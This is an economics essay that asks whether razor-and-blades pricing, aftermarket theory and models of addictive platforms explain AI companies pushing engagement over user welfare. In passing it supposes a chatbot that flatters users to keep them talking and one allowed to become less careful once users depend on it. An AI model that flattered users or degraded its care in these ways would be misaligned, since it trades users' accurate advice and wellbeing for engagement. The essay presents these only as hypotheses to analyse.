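# Does razor-and-blades pricing explain whether AI companies favour engagement over user welfare?

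## The pricing model and the claim about AI

Razor-and-blades pricing, also called bait and hook, means selling a durable product at or below cost and making the profit on compatible refills. The name "razor-and-blades" comes from King Camp Gillette's safety razor, although his early razors were expensive. Inkjet printers are a familiar example. Manufacturers sell the printers at low prices, sometimes below the cost of building them, and charge far more for ink cartridges than the cartridges cost to make.

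Some invented figures show the mechanism. Suppose a printer costs $100 to make and sells for $60, while a cartridge costs $5 to make and sells for $25. The maker loses $40 on the printer and gains $20 on each cartridge, so the second cartridge clears the loss and the third brings the first profit. In general, if the printer sells for P and costs C, and each cartridge sells for p and costs c, a customer who buys n cartridges is worth

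(P − C) + n(p − c)

to the maker. Here c is the marginal cost, meaning what it costs the seller to supply one more unit, and p − c is the margin. The scheme stands or falls with n. A household that prints ten pages a year leaves the maker with a loss, and so does one that fills its printer with another firm's ink. Printer makers have therefore patented parts of their cartridges and built printers that refuse other brands. Such measures raise the switching cost, which is what a customer loses in money, time or data by moving to another supplier. High switching costs amount to lock-in.

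Sellers also charge little for other reasons. A supermarket that sells milk as a loss leader hopes shoppers will buy other groceries too, but they can use the milk without buying anything else. A free sample is a small amount of the same product and leaves the customer with nothing durable to refill. With an introductory price, a company sells its product cheaply until it has won customers, then raises the price. Razor-and-blades pricing requires no later increase because the ink is expensive from the start.

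Much of the popular worry about cheap AI is about introductory prices. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) describes low-cost consumer subscriptions as among the most heavily subsidised AI products and compares them with the cheap Uber rides and DoorDash deliveries that venture capital once helped to pay for. Uber passengers later paid more for the same ride, whereas razor-and-blades pricing makes its money on a separate refill. A rise in AI subscription prices would therefore fit the comparison with Uber, but would not by itself be evidence of razor-and-blades pricing.

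### How companies sell AI

Running a trained model to answer a request, called inference, takes computing time on expensive chips, so every use adds a cost. That cost depends partly on the length of the text, which companies count in tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) includes this cost in an economic model of a chatbot platform. The platform can improve its service by using a more capable model, using more tokens per answer or allowing more use, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A printer maker takes its loss on a printer once, at the sale, but a free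 chatbot user costs the company a little more with each question.

Companies recover these costs in several ways, often from the same user. OpenAI offers a free tier of ChatGPT with usage limits, and in January 2026 it brought a cheap plan called Go to the United States at $8 a month (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). Go and the more expensive plans are flat subscriptions, which means the customer pays a fixed periodic fee for use up to a limit instead of paying for each request. A subscriber's utilisation is the share of that limit they use. Because utilisation varies, one subscriber can cost the company many times more to serve than another who pays the same fee.

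A subscriber who reaches a usage limit can wait for it to reset or pay to continue. Most paid Claude plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, if the subscriber has switched on usage credits, requests beyond the limit draw on a prepaid balance. The subscriber can cap monthly spending or remove the cap, and can set the balance to top up automatically. OpenAI has a similar scheme for its coding agent Codex and its office tools, described in *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*. In the office tools, a million tokens of output from GPT-6 Astra use 1,250 credits. OpenAI also sells an instant reset of the weekly limit. According to *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets*, this brings the subscriber's next weekly allowance forward and does not add an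 extra one.

Businesses more often pay for what they use. Their software calls a model through an API, an interface for programs, and the AI company charges for each token. Anthropic's usage-based Enterprise plans include no allowance, so customers pay for every token. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from metered use. Kahn puts enterprise customers' consumption-based fees at $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026.

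Advertising is the newest source of income. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026 with adult users of the Free and Go tiers in the United States, and by August it had launched them in five more countries. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company writes that advertisements help to fund the infrastructure behind these tiers and do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Free users can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) lists four pricing options for a consumer service: free, free with advertising, a low fee with advertising, and a high fee without it. ChatGPT now offers all four, if the opt-out for Free users counts as the first.

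### Four links in the claim

The claim about AI is roughly that companies will sell an attractive and safe "base model" below cost, recover the money through recurring fees, and so push people to use AI more than is good for them.

The phrase "base model" is ambiguous. In everyday commerce it means the cheapest version of a product, but in machine learning it means a model that has gone through only pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that such a model continues whatever text it receives and does not follow instructions. It also reproduces misinformation and toxic language from its training data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise describes base models as lacking any additional optimisation for safety. In the technical sense, a "safe base model" is therefore close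 to a contradiction, and a company would be unlikely to use one to attract the public. "Entry product" is a better term for whatever a customer gets cheaply or free at the start.

With that settled, the claim comes apart into four links:

1. The company sells the entry product below cost.
2. Recurring fees recoup the loss at a high margin.
3. The company's profit rises with use.
4. The company therefore promotes use that harms users.

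Any of these can be true when the next is false. A company can lose money on a free service and never recover it. It can earn a high margin on a fee that doesn't change with use. It can also profit from heavy use that its customers are happy with.

Whether an entry product sells below cost depends on which costs are counted. Kahn reports that in the same six months, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and for developing future models. A subscription might easily cover the inference it uses but contribute nothing to research. The razor-and-blades pattern concerns the loss on each unit sold, so the relevant figure is the marginal cost, although it is fair to call such a subscription "subsidised" when describing the company's overall finances.

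To recoup the loss, a company must charge more than marginal cost and keep its customers. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers without long commitments, who can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has been moving enterprise customers to multi-year deals with minimum spending in exchange for cheaper tokens. *How should AI be priced?*, a Toulouse School of Economics paper, uses an economic model to suggest that when a cheap open-source competitor such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek arrives, low-value users will switch to it and the incumbent does best to lower prices for its mid-range users, much as if a printer maker had to cut the price of ink.

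A printer buyer repays the discount by buying cartridges, but someone who uses a free chatbot for years and never subscribes repays nothing, so the company must find the money elsewhere. That gives it a reason to convert free users, though the strength of that reason varies. In the model in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), moving a user who is close to subscribing into the paid tier becomes more attractive as the inference cost of each free query rises, and less attractive as the cost of serving subscribers rises.

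How extra use affects profit depends on how the company earns money. Suppose one more request costs the company c to answer. If the customer pays a metered price p for it, profit changes by p − c. If a flat subscription covers the request, the company receives nothing extra and loses c. If the request brings in advertising revenue a, profit changes by a − c. These are only the immediate effects, and a subscriber who uses the service often may be more likely to renew. Still, the phrase "recurring fees" covers both contracts under which the same request earns money and contracts under which it loses money.

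Engagement is measured use, such as session length, messages sent or daily visits. User welfare is how well off that use leaves a person, judged by the person's own considered view or by measured outcomes. The two can rise together, so the claim matters only where they diverge. For example, a stockbroker who earns a commission on every trade may buy and sell a client's shares more often than is good for the client. Similarly, a chatbot company might benefit from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, if flattery keeps people talking. But earning money from use does not by itself make a seller encourage more of it. Anthropic's page on usage credits advises subscribers to choose cheaper models for most tasks and to start new conversations for new topics, both of which reduce what they spend. A help page is weak evidence of how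 a company designs its products, however.

In the model of Ji and colleagues, advertising can leave even subscribers who see no advertisements worse off. The platform offers poorer service on its middle plans, which makes them weaker alternatives to the premium plan, so it can charge more for the premium plan without improving it. The loss comes entirely through prices and quality. Evidence of such a loss would count against the companies' treatment of their users, but it would neither support nor weaken the claim about excessive use.

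### What would be the razor, and what the blade

A printer and its cartridge are clearly separate products, but in AI at least four pairs could fill the roles of razor and blades. One pair involves model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which some developers let anyone download.

| Candidate razor | Candidate blade | What would count as the refill | Where the comparison is loose |
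|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier | Paid plan | The monthly fee | The free tier works without the plan, which replaces it |
| Flat subscription | Extra credits | Credits or a limit reset, bought when the allowance runs out | The subscription already earns a fee |
| Free model weights | Computing | Chip time to run the model | Other firms sell computing and may collect the profit |
| App | Advertising | Users' attention, which advertisers pay for | The user buys nothing |

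Extra credits look most like printer ink, because Anthropic's credits work only with an active paid plan, much as a cartridge fits only its own printer. But Anthropic charges its standard API rates for them, so subscribers who use up their allowance pay no mark-up for being tied to the plan. Any high margin like the one on razor blades would be in the API rates, which customers without a subscription also pay.

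None of these pairings refers to safety. The printer formula contains two prices, two costs and a number of refills, so a printer's safety matters only if it affects sales. In the claim about AI, safety is likewise one of several qualities that attract customers. Companies do treat it as a selling point. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, notes that Anthropic, explaining to regulators why businesses choose Claude, cites its design to follow written rules about safety and honesty. Razor-and-blades pricing doesn't explain whether a company would keep a product safe once customers depended on it. But a subscriber who buys credits, unlike a printer owner who buys ink, gets more of the same service, so a company that let safety slip to sell more credits would be changing what attracted the customer.

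### What the evidence can test

Economic theory can show whether one link follows from another under stated assumptions, such as whether a high margin on refills must make a seller want more use, but not whether AI companies meet those assumptions. The history of razors, printers and consoles shows how sellers and buyers behaved when the refill was a physical object with a known price. It applies to AI only to the extent that the pairings in the table hold.

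List prices and usage limits show what a customer pays for more use, and therefore whether the company sells any equivalent of a razor blade refill, but not what that use costs the company. Company accounts give a better indication of the profit margin, but a single figure for the cost of serving tokens may combine light and heavy users, and a company can profit from one group while losing money on the other.

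The best evidence about harm comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots or different amounts of use and then measure how they fare. Such an experiment can show that a design raises engagement and lowers welfare, but not why a company adopted it. The "therefore" in the fourth link is a claim about the company's reasons, so testing it requires evidence of what the company knew and chose, either from internal records or from product changes that follow a change in how the product earns money.

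## What economic theory says about cheap products with costly refills

The formula for profit from a printer customer, (P − C) + n(p − c), treats the number of cartridges n as fixed. But people print less when ink costs more, and they will pay less for a printer if they expect its ink to be expensive, so the maker has to choose the two prices together. Economists call this kind of pricing a two-part tariff, in which the customer pays an entry fee P and then p for each unit of use, or P + pn in total.

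### The two-part tariff

The standard analysis is Oi's *A Disneyland Dilemma* (1971). The title refers to an amusement park that could charge visitors for entry and again for each ride.

Take a park where all visitors have the same tastes and an extra ride costs the park c. At a price of p, a visitor takes x(p) rides. The visitor's consumer surplus, S(p), is the amount by which they value those rides above what they pay for them, and it is also the highest entry fee they will accept. Leaving aside the cost of letting people in, the park earns from each visitor

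S(p) + (p − c)x(p)

If the park raises the ride price by a cent, it collects an extra cent on every ride but must cut the entry fee by the same total amount, because the visitor's surplus has shrunk. The visitor also takes fewer rides, and the park loses p − c in profit on each ride not taken. So as long as p is above c, the park gains by lowering the ride price. Its best price is p = c, and all of its profit then comes from the entry fee. *Oi's Disneyland Dilemma* (1998), a set of teaching notes from Clemson University, gives the same derivation in calculus. Hsu and Kiefer, in *Perfect Price Discrimination is not So Perfect*, describe Oi's analysis as the foundation of the accepted theory.

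When customers are identical, a seller therefore does best by charging a high price for the razor and selling blades at cost, the reverse of razor-and-blades pricing. The seller then earns nothing on an extra blade and has no reason to encourage more shaving.

The result changes when customers differ. Let a ride cost the park $2, and let one visitor take 10 − p rides and a keener one 12 − p. At $2 a ride, the first visitor has a surplus of $32, so the park can charge both of them $32 at the gate and earn $64. If it charges $3 a ride, it must cut the entry fee to $24.50 to keep the first visitor, but it also earns $1 on each of 16 rides, and its profit comes to $65. (If it gave up on the first visitor, it could charge the keener one $50 at the gate, and would earn only that.) For two customers like these, the best margin is

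p − c = (rides taken by the visitor with the larger surplus − rides taken by the other) ÷ (total rides lost when the price rises by $1)

Here that is (9 − 7) ÷ 2, or $1. The most profitable per-use price is therefore above marginal cost when the customer whom a high entry fee would drive away is also the lighter user. Schmalensee (2015), in *Pricing the razor*, gives Oi's more general result that a monopolist should always price blades above cost if every blade costs the same to make and customers' demand curves differ but do not cross. When the curves do not cross, the keener customer wants more blades at every price.

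But demand curves can cross. A lawyer might ask a chatbot a few very valuable questions a month, while a student chats with it for hours but would leave if the fee rose by a few dollars. The entry fee might then drive away the heavier user, so the margin in the formula turns negative and the seller earns most by charging less per use than each use costs. In *Uniform Two-Part Tariffs and below Marginal Cost Prices*, Cassou and Hause (1999) examined two types of customer with different linear demands and found that pricing use below cost maximises profit across large regions of their model. A flat subscription goes further and charges nothing per use up to its limit.

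A high price for blades does not imply a loss on razors. Schmalensee found that selling the razor below cost is never a monopolist's best choice when customers' demand curves are parallel straight lines, spread evenly between light and heavy users. It sometimes is when there are just two types of customer, whose linear demands do not cross. Even a monopolist can therefore have one of the first two links of the claim about AI, a loss on the entry product and a high margin on the recurring fee, without the other. Competition also weakens the case for a high recurring margin. In *Multiproduct Two Part Tariffs*, Calem and Spulber (1984) found that when a few firms compete for customers of a single type, per-use prices settle at marginal cost.

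One of Oi's applications, IBM's computer rentals, resembles an AI subscription more closely than any printer does. According to the Clemson notes, IBM charged a monthly fee that included a certain number of hours, plus a fixed rate for each additional hour. AI plans that combine a usage limit with paid credits have the same structure.

Advertising leads to different pricing because the seller earns money from use even when the user pays nothing for it. *Nonlinear Pricing with Under-Utilization* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2022) shows that the seller of such a product does best with tiers in which an extra unit of use is free. A per-use charge would discourage the use that brings in advertising money. For a chatbot, this reasoning holds only if a request earns more from advertisers than it costs to answer.

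### Refills as a meter

When a printer maker sells a printer, it cannot tell whether the customer will print ten pages a year or ten thousand. Customers who print more probably get more value from the printer and would have paid more for it. A markup on cartridges lets the maker charge these customers more, because they buy more cartridges. Economists call this metering. If the margin on a cartridge is $20, a household that buys two a year contributes $40 a year and an office that buys twenty contributes $400, although both paid the same for their printers.

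Metering can benefit customers as well as sellers. The OECD's *Competition Issues in Aftermarkets* (2017), a background note for competition authorities, explains that charging heavy users more lets a seller offer a lower price to people who would otherwise not buy. Metering works badly when how much customers use a product doesn't reflect how much they value it, as with the lawyer and the student.

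Under metering, profit rises with use, which is the third link in the claim about AI. But the margin that produces this profit also makes customers use less. In the park, the keener visitor takes nine rides at $3 and would take ten at $2, the park's cost per ride. If the park persuaded that visitor to take a tenth ride at $3, it would earn another $1, while the visitor would pay $3 for a ride worth about $2.50 to them. Profit would rise and the visitor's welfare would fall, but this depends on persuasion. Without it, customers who judge their own use correctly will use a product less when its refills carry a margin than when they sell at cost. Overuse requires something more, such as customers who misjudge their future use.

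### Switching costs

Oi's visitors know both prices before they reach the gate. Printer buyers, by contrast, commit to a printer first and pay for most of their ink later, when switching brands would mean buying another printer. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of research on such switching costs, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) trace them to investments that a customer would have to repeat with a new seller, such as buying equipment or learning to use a product. Loyalty schemes such as frequent-flyer programmes create switching costs by contract, and some switching costs are purely psychological. The survey cites a study by Shum (1999), who estimated that changing breakfast cereal cost the average household $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Such estimates are rough, since they assume that shoppers ignore how today's choice will affect them later.

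The simplest model has two identical sellers, one customer and two periods, and the sellers cannot commit in the first period to a price for the second. Say a printer costs $100 to make, a lifetime's ink costs $20, and changing brands would cost the customer $40. Once the customer owns a printer, switching to the rival would cost them $60, made up of $20 for ink and $40 for changing brands. The original seller can therefore charge just under $60 for ink. Both sellers anticipate this $40 profit and compete for it by cutting the price of the printer to $60. The customer pays $120 in total, which is what the printer and ink cost to make.

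Suppose the printer costs c₁ to make, the ink costs c₂, and switching sellers costs the customer s. The printer sells for c₁ − s and the ink for c₂ + s, so the customer pays c₁ + c₂ in total, whatever the value of s. A higher switching cost only lowers the price of the printer and raises the price of the ink by the same amount. Even customers who never think about ink get this deal, because only the sellers need to look ahead.

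Prices in this model follow the razor-and-blades pattern, but customers don't overpay overall. Farrell and Klemperer consider the model a misleading guide to real markets. It assumes that each customer buys a fixed amount, whereas real customers respond to prices and so buy too many cheap printers and too little expensive ink. A very low entry price also attracts people who will never buy a refill, especially if the price would have to fall below zero to return all the later profit to customers. Sellers may then compete through advertising instead, which uses up the profit without giving customers a better deal.

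A company that sells the same thing to old and new customers, as with a monthly subscription, often has to set one price for everybody, high enough to profit from locked-in customers and low enough to attract new ones. A company with many locked-in customers leans towards the higher price, which lets its smaller rivals charge more too. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices and profits overall.

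The theory predicts that customers will use a product too little when refills are expensive, whereas the claim about AI is that they will use it too much. According to the survey, a seller can also exploit locked-in customers just as well by lowering quality as by raising the price. For example, an AI company could gain from letting its chatbot become less careful once users depended on it, even if it sold them no extra messages.

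### Kodak and the dispute over aftermarkets

A product's aftermarket consists of the refills, spare parts and repairs that customers buy for it once they own it. In a case about Kodak's photocopiers, US courts considered whether a company can overcharge in the aftermarket while it faces strong competition for the original product.

When independent repair firms began to service Kodak's copying and micrographic machines, Kodak restricted their access to spare parts, and the firms sued. They alleged that Kodak had unlawfully tied its repair service to its parts and had monopolised both markets. Kodak argued that it had no market power in equipment, so if it charged too much for parts or service, customers would buy another company's machines. Arnold & Porter's *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak* (2012) quotes Kodak's argument that the repair firms' theory "simply makes no economic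 sense".

In *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services, Inc.* (1992), a divided US Supreme Court refused to accept this argument as a rule of law. Kodak controlled nearly all of the parts market and 80% to 95% of the service market, and there was no evidence that its equipment sales had dropped after it raised its service prices. The Court thought information and switching costs could explain the lack of a drop. Customers who find it hard to work out the lifetime cost of a machine may not notice high repair prices when they choose one, and those who already own one cannot easily switch. The Court decided only that the case should not end without a trial, not that Kodak had broken the law.

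In *Market Power in Antitrust*, the economist Benjamin Klein criticised the majority's reasoning, and other economists took sides. Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition in equipment tends to return any overcharge on refills to customers as a discount on the equipment. The two-period model has the same result, with buyers paying $40 too much for the ink and getting $40 off the printer. In a passage quoted by the OECD, Shapiro concluded that "significant or long-lived consumer injury" from a monopolised aftermarket is probably rare, especially when the equipment market is competitive.

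Borenstein, MacKie-Mason and Netz replied that some overcharge survives even strong competition. Suppose a maker has 1,000 printers in use, sells cartridges at cost and hopes to sell 100 more printers this year. If it raises the price of a cartridge by $1, new buyers who foresee the increase will expect a cheaper printer to make up for it, so the maker gains nothing from them. But the 1,000 existing owners cannot renegotiate what they paid for their printers, so a small increase is profitable. A large increase would drive away too many new customers. In their formal model, which Farrell and Klemperer summarise, two firms sell equipment and later service it. The price of service settles between marginal cost and the monopoly price, even if the two firms' products differ only because of switching costs.

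The two sides largely agree that competition for equipment sales limits the industry's overall profits and the harm to consumers. Today's locked-in owners were once new customers and may have received a discount then. According to *When Does Aftermarket Monopolization Soften Foremarket Competition?* (2016), the two sides disagree about whether manufacturers will charge high prices to the customers they already have.

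An aftermarket monopoly can also prevent waste. Carlton and Waldman, in *Competition, Monopoly, and Aftermarkets*, consider a maker that sells new machines above cost while independent firms sell repairs at cost. Owners then keep repairing old machines when replacing them would use fewer resources. If the maker also controls repairs, it can remove this distortion by raising their price. This defence applies better to spare parts than to ink or computing time, which don't extend a machine's life.

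The *Kodak* ruling has had less effect than its critics feared. *The Fall of the Kodak Aftermarket Doctrine* (2004), from the law firm Faegre Drinker, described the ruling as dying a slow death in the lower courts, and the OECD found in 2017 that authorities and courts accept aftermarket claims only in limited circumstances. According to the OECD, the likelihood of harm depends on whether customers can work out the lifetime cost when they buy, how easily they can leave later, and whether a reputation for overcharging would lose the seller new business. These factors are useful for judging whether AI companies overcharge, but they have little bearing on overuse, because in both camps' accounts the customer decides how much to buy and buys less when the price rises.

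### When a rival sells the refill

All of these arguments assume that customers have to come back to the same seller. In the printer example, the maker again loses $40 by selling a $100 printer for $60, and the cartridges, which cost $5 to make, now sell for $30. The maker earns $25 on each cartridge, so it recovers its loss after 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6 cartridges. A customer who buys ten cartridges from the maker over the life of the printer brings in a profit of $210. If the customer buys them all from another seller, the maker loses $40.

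Now a rival offers a compatible cartridge for $10. If it works equally well, every customer can save $20 a cartridge by switching, and the maker is left with a $40 loss on each printer it sells. If the maker matches that price, its margin falls to $5 a cartridge, and it needs to sell eight cartridges per printer to recover the loss instead of 1.6. If the rival has the same costs, it can still go lower, and once the price reaches $5 the maker can't recover the loss however many cartridges it sells. The maker could raise the printer's price to $100 or more, but then it would no longer be using razor-and-blades pricing.

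| Price of the maker's cartridge | Margin | Cartridges needed to recover $40 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $25 | 1.6 |
| $10 | $5 | 8 |
| $5 | $0 | Never recovered |

The rival never has to sell a printer, an advantage the maker cannot copy. Picker (2011) makes the same point about razors in *The Razors-and-Blades Myth(s)*. If a competitor is willing to lose money on handles, a firm does better to let it and sell only blades. Picker also cites a 2010 manuscript by Heubrandner, Lambrecht and Skiera, who argue that a firm cannot price the durable product below marginal cost when competitors can make compatible refills.

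In practice the plan can still partly work, because some customers trust the original brand or never look for another. If someone uses 16 cartridges over the life of a printer, the maker breaks even by selling them only a tenth of those cartridges at $30. When the printer's discount is small and its owners print a lot, the maker can break even although they buy most of their cartridges elsewhere.

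### What the model needs

Razor-and-blades pricing works as a way of making money under four conditions:

1. The entry product is durable. The seller takes the loss once, and one sale can lead to many refills.
2. Only the seller can supply the refills, whether because of patents, technical barriers or a contract. Strong brand loyalty can partly make up for the lack of these.
3. Each refill sells for more than its marginal cost.
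4. Buyers stay long enough to purchase more than (C − P) ÷ (p − c) refills.

A free chatbot account already strains the first condition, because the company's loss on it grows with use instead of ending at the sale.

The fourth condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a low entry price does not make customers stay. Picker notes that the owner of a free razor loses nothing by accepting another company's free razor. Buyers are much more likely to stay with an expensive entry product, such as a games console. Customers may also stay because of something they have built up through use, such as a library of e-books that only one company's reader can open. Using razor blades builds up nothing similar, but a chatbot's record of past conversations might keep users if it improves the answers and they cannot take it elsewhere.

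## When a seller gains from use that users regret

Refill margins, fixed fees, advertising income and renewals all fit into one formula. Suppose a customer pays a fixed fee F plus a price p for each use, and uses the product q times. Each use costs the seller c and brings in a from advertisers. R(q) is the profit the seller expects to make later if the customer renews, which may depend on how much they use the product now. The seller's profit from the customer is

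F + (p − c)q + aq + R(q)

and one more use changes it by

p − c + a + R′(q)

Here R′(q) is the extra renewal profit that comes from one more use. The fixed fee drops out because the customer pays it anyway.

The table applies this to invented figures. A renewal is worth $50 in future profit, and one more request makes a light subscriber 0.2 percentage points more likely to renew, which is worth 10 cents. A heavy subscriber will renew anyway.

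| One more unit of use | p | c | a | R′(q) | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink cartridge | $25 | $5 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| API request | 5¢ | 2¢ | 0 | 0 | 3¢ |
| Request from a light subscriber | 0 | 2¢ | 0 | 10¢ | 8¢ |
| Request from a heavy subscriber | 0 | 2¢ | 0 | 0 | −2¢ |
| Request on a free tier with advertising | 0 | 2¢ | 3¢ | 0 | 1¢ |

A company that charges a flat subscription therefore gains when users renew, but not when they make more requests. It wants light subscribers to use the service enough to keep paying, and beyond that point each request only adds to its costs. A company that sells cartridges or API requests keeps gaining as use rises. On the free tier, whether the company gains from more use depends on what advertisers pay. If they paid 1 cent a request instead of 3, the company would lose a cent on each request and would want people to make fewer.

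A company can increase use by making its product more helpful or harder to put down, and in the short run these gains are the same either way. In standard economic theory, only greater helpfulness works, because customers stop when another use is worth less to them than the money and time it takes. More use then means customers are better served, so rewarding a company for use doesn't reward it for harm. A seller can profit from regretted use, meaning use that people would on reflection rather have done without, only if what people do differs from what they want.

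### Customers who misjudge their own use

Some goods are tempting because the pleasure comes now and the cost later, as with gambling or shopping on a credit card. With a gym, the effort comes first and the benefit later. People who overestimate their self-control will gamble more and exercise less than they expect to.

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Overestimating Self-Control*, looked for this error in the contract choices and daily attendance of 7,978 members of three US health clubs. Members on flat monthly fees went so rarely that, on average, they paid more per visit than if they had paid each time. In separate theoretical work, the same two economists concluded that a seller earns the most from such customers by charging more than cost for each use of a tempting good and lowering the fixed fee, or by charging less than cost for each use and raising the fixed fee when the good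 is one people mean to use but neglect.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a customer expects to use the product x times but will actually use it q times, and compares contracts by the total they expect to pay, T = F + px. The seller's profit is then

T + p(q − x) − cq

If the seller raises p by $1 and cuts F by x dollars, the customer expects to pay the same total, but the seller earns q − x dollars more. The seller therefore gains if the customer uses the product more than expected, and loses if the customer uses it less.

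For example, a customer of a gambling site expects to play 5 games a month and plays 10. A $10 fee with games at $1 and a $5 fee with games at $2 both look like $15 a month. The site collects $20 with the higher fee and $25 with the lower one. A gym member, meanwhile, expects to make 10 visits and makes 4. A $20 fee plus $2 a visit looks the same to that member as a flat $40, but the gym collects only $28 if it charges for visits. (These sums hold actual use constant, although a higher price per game would also make people play less.)

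The contract for tempting goods looks like razor-and-blades pricing, and the seller's extra profit comes from the uses that customers did not plan. A flat AI subscription looks more like the gym's contract, which is most profitable when people pay but stay away. Those customers waste money through underuse, not overuse. Sellers of both kinds of goods also gain from switching costs and from fees due later, because customers underestimate how likely they are to renew.

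Usage credits and API tokens sold above cost would fit the contract for tempting goods if customers use more than they expect to. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) provides some anecdotal evidence that they do, mentioning colleagues who spent their research budgets at an alarming rate and a student who accidentally used up a whole course's tokens. But these people misjudged the cost of their work, which is different from giving in to temptation.

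### Prices that buyers overlook

Some customers do not think about refills when they choose a product. Gabaix and Laibson model these customers in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). They cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought their printers, although ink cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life.

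The main example in Gabaix and Laibson's paper is a hotel. A room costs $100 to supply, and a guest who hasn't thought ahead spends another $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition brings the price of the room down to $80. A rival could charge $100, include the extras and warn people about the first hotel. But a guest who hears the warning can still book the first hotel and avoid the extras, for instance by bringing a mobile phone. If the inconvenience is worth $10, the stay costs that guest $90, which is better than $100. The paper calls this the "curse of debiasing". Customers who understand the scheme are less profitable to every hotel, so no hotel has a reason to explain it.

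Hotels in the model hide the price of extras when the share of careless guests, who don't think ahead, is above a threshold. The threshold is the dollar value of the trouble it takes to avoid the extras, divided by the highest price a hotel can charge for them. In this example it is $10 ÷ $20, or half. If 60% of guests are careless, the average guest spends $12 on extras, so competition sets the room price at $88. Careless guests pay $108 in total, while careful guests pay $88 and go to $10 worth of trouble, for a total of $98. If only 40% are careless, hotels reveal the price of the extras and cut it to $10, rooms cost $90, and everybody pays $100.

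Gabaix and Laibson are replying to Shapiro, who expected manufacturers to win customers by advertising a low lifetime cost. They show that hidden prices can survive strong competition even when advertising is free. The first two links in the claim about AI, a loss on the entry product and a high margin on recurring fees, can therefore persist in a crowded market. But the model does not support the fourth link, because the problem is again too little use. Careless guests overpay, and the waste comes from careful guests who go without extras that cost nothing to supply.

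AI companies are less secretive than the hotel because they publish their token prices. But the bill also depends on how many tokens a task will take, which is much harder to foresee.

### Why engagement can mislead

A company might also promote regretted use without meaning to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose sole aim is to make its users happy, but which can observe only their behaviour. Each user has two selves. The thoughtful self decides whether to visit the platform and when it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts to each post or video, and if it likes one, the user goes straight on to the next before the thoughtful self can decide whether to stop.

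Each item is worth v to the thoughtful self while its interest lasts, and W is what the user could gain by spending the time elsewhere. After each item, the thoughtful self stays interested with probability s. The impulsive self takes over with probability m, which the paper calls moreishness. On average, the thoughtful self wants 1/(1 − s) items, and the impulsive self adds another m/(1 − m) that take up time and bring no benefit. The user's expected gain from a visit is

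(v − W)/(1 − s) − mW/(1 − m)

Let v be 1.5, W be 1 and s be 0.9. With no moreishness, the user looks at 10 items on average and gains 5. If m rises to 0.8, the session grows to 14 items and the gain shrinks to 1. At m = 5/6, the session reaches 15 items and the gain is zero. If m is any higher, the user stops visiting.

A platform that tests small changes and keeps whatever lengthens sessions will drift towards that point, seeing only rising engagement as it does. It would see the same rise if it made its content more interesting. With no moreishness and a thoughtful self that wants 15 items, the session is just as long and the user gains 7.5. Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat moreishness as always bad, because if more compelling items are also more valuable, engagement and the user's gain can increase together for a while before they diverge.

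This complicates the fourth link, because the platform in the model has no profit motive. If people regret long chatbot sessions, the cause might be how the company earns money, or its designers might be treating session length as a sign of satisfaction. A company with flat subscriptions could lose money by making this mistake, since it would pay to serve the unwanted items too.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model fits a video feed better than a chatbot, because a chatbot user has to write the next message and so gets a chance to stop. The model assumes that users know on average what a visit will be worth to them and stay away if it isn't worthwhile. They may gain nothing from the platform, but they don't expect to lose by visiting it. Users would suffer lasting harm only if they kept misjudging their visits, or if visiting had effects that the model leaves out, such as forming a habit that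 changes what they enjoy.

### Competition for attention

Ichihashi and Kim's *Addictive Platforms* (2022) adds the profit motive. In the model, platforms are free to use and earn more the longer people use them. Each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive service is less worthwhile to join, but people who have joined want to spend more time on it. Users know this in advance and can protect themselves by not joining, but they can't join and then protect themselves by using the service cautiously.

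In the paper's numerical example, a user with plenty of time and only one platform available would spend about 0.69 units of time on it if it had no addictive features. The platform makes itself more addictive until the user spends 1 unit, about 44% more, and is no better off than if they stayed away. A competitor can help this user, who can then refuse the worse service and use the other.

When time is scarce, competition instead makes platforms more addictive. A monopolist that already gets all of a user's free time gains nothing by being addictive, whereas two platforms each try to take time from the other. A legal limit on total screen time doesn't remove this rivalry. But the result depends on people using several services. If they could join only one, they would choose a service with no addictive features, and platforms would have to offer it.

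Ichihashi and Kim also consider platforms that charge a price unrelated to use, as Netflix does. Addictiveness then falls to zero because extra time brings in no money. But if the total time users spend is fixed and there are at least two platforms, users are better off with free, addictive services than with non-addictive ones at the prices competing platforms would charge.

Two simplifications in the model matter for chatbots. The first is that extra time costs these platforms nothing to serve, whereas extra time with a chatbot costs money. The second is that paying users pay only once. A company that depends on renewals can gain from making its product habit-forming even if it charges a flat fee, up to the point where the subscriber is sure to stay.

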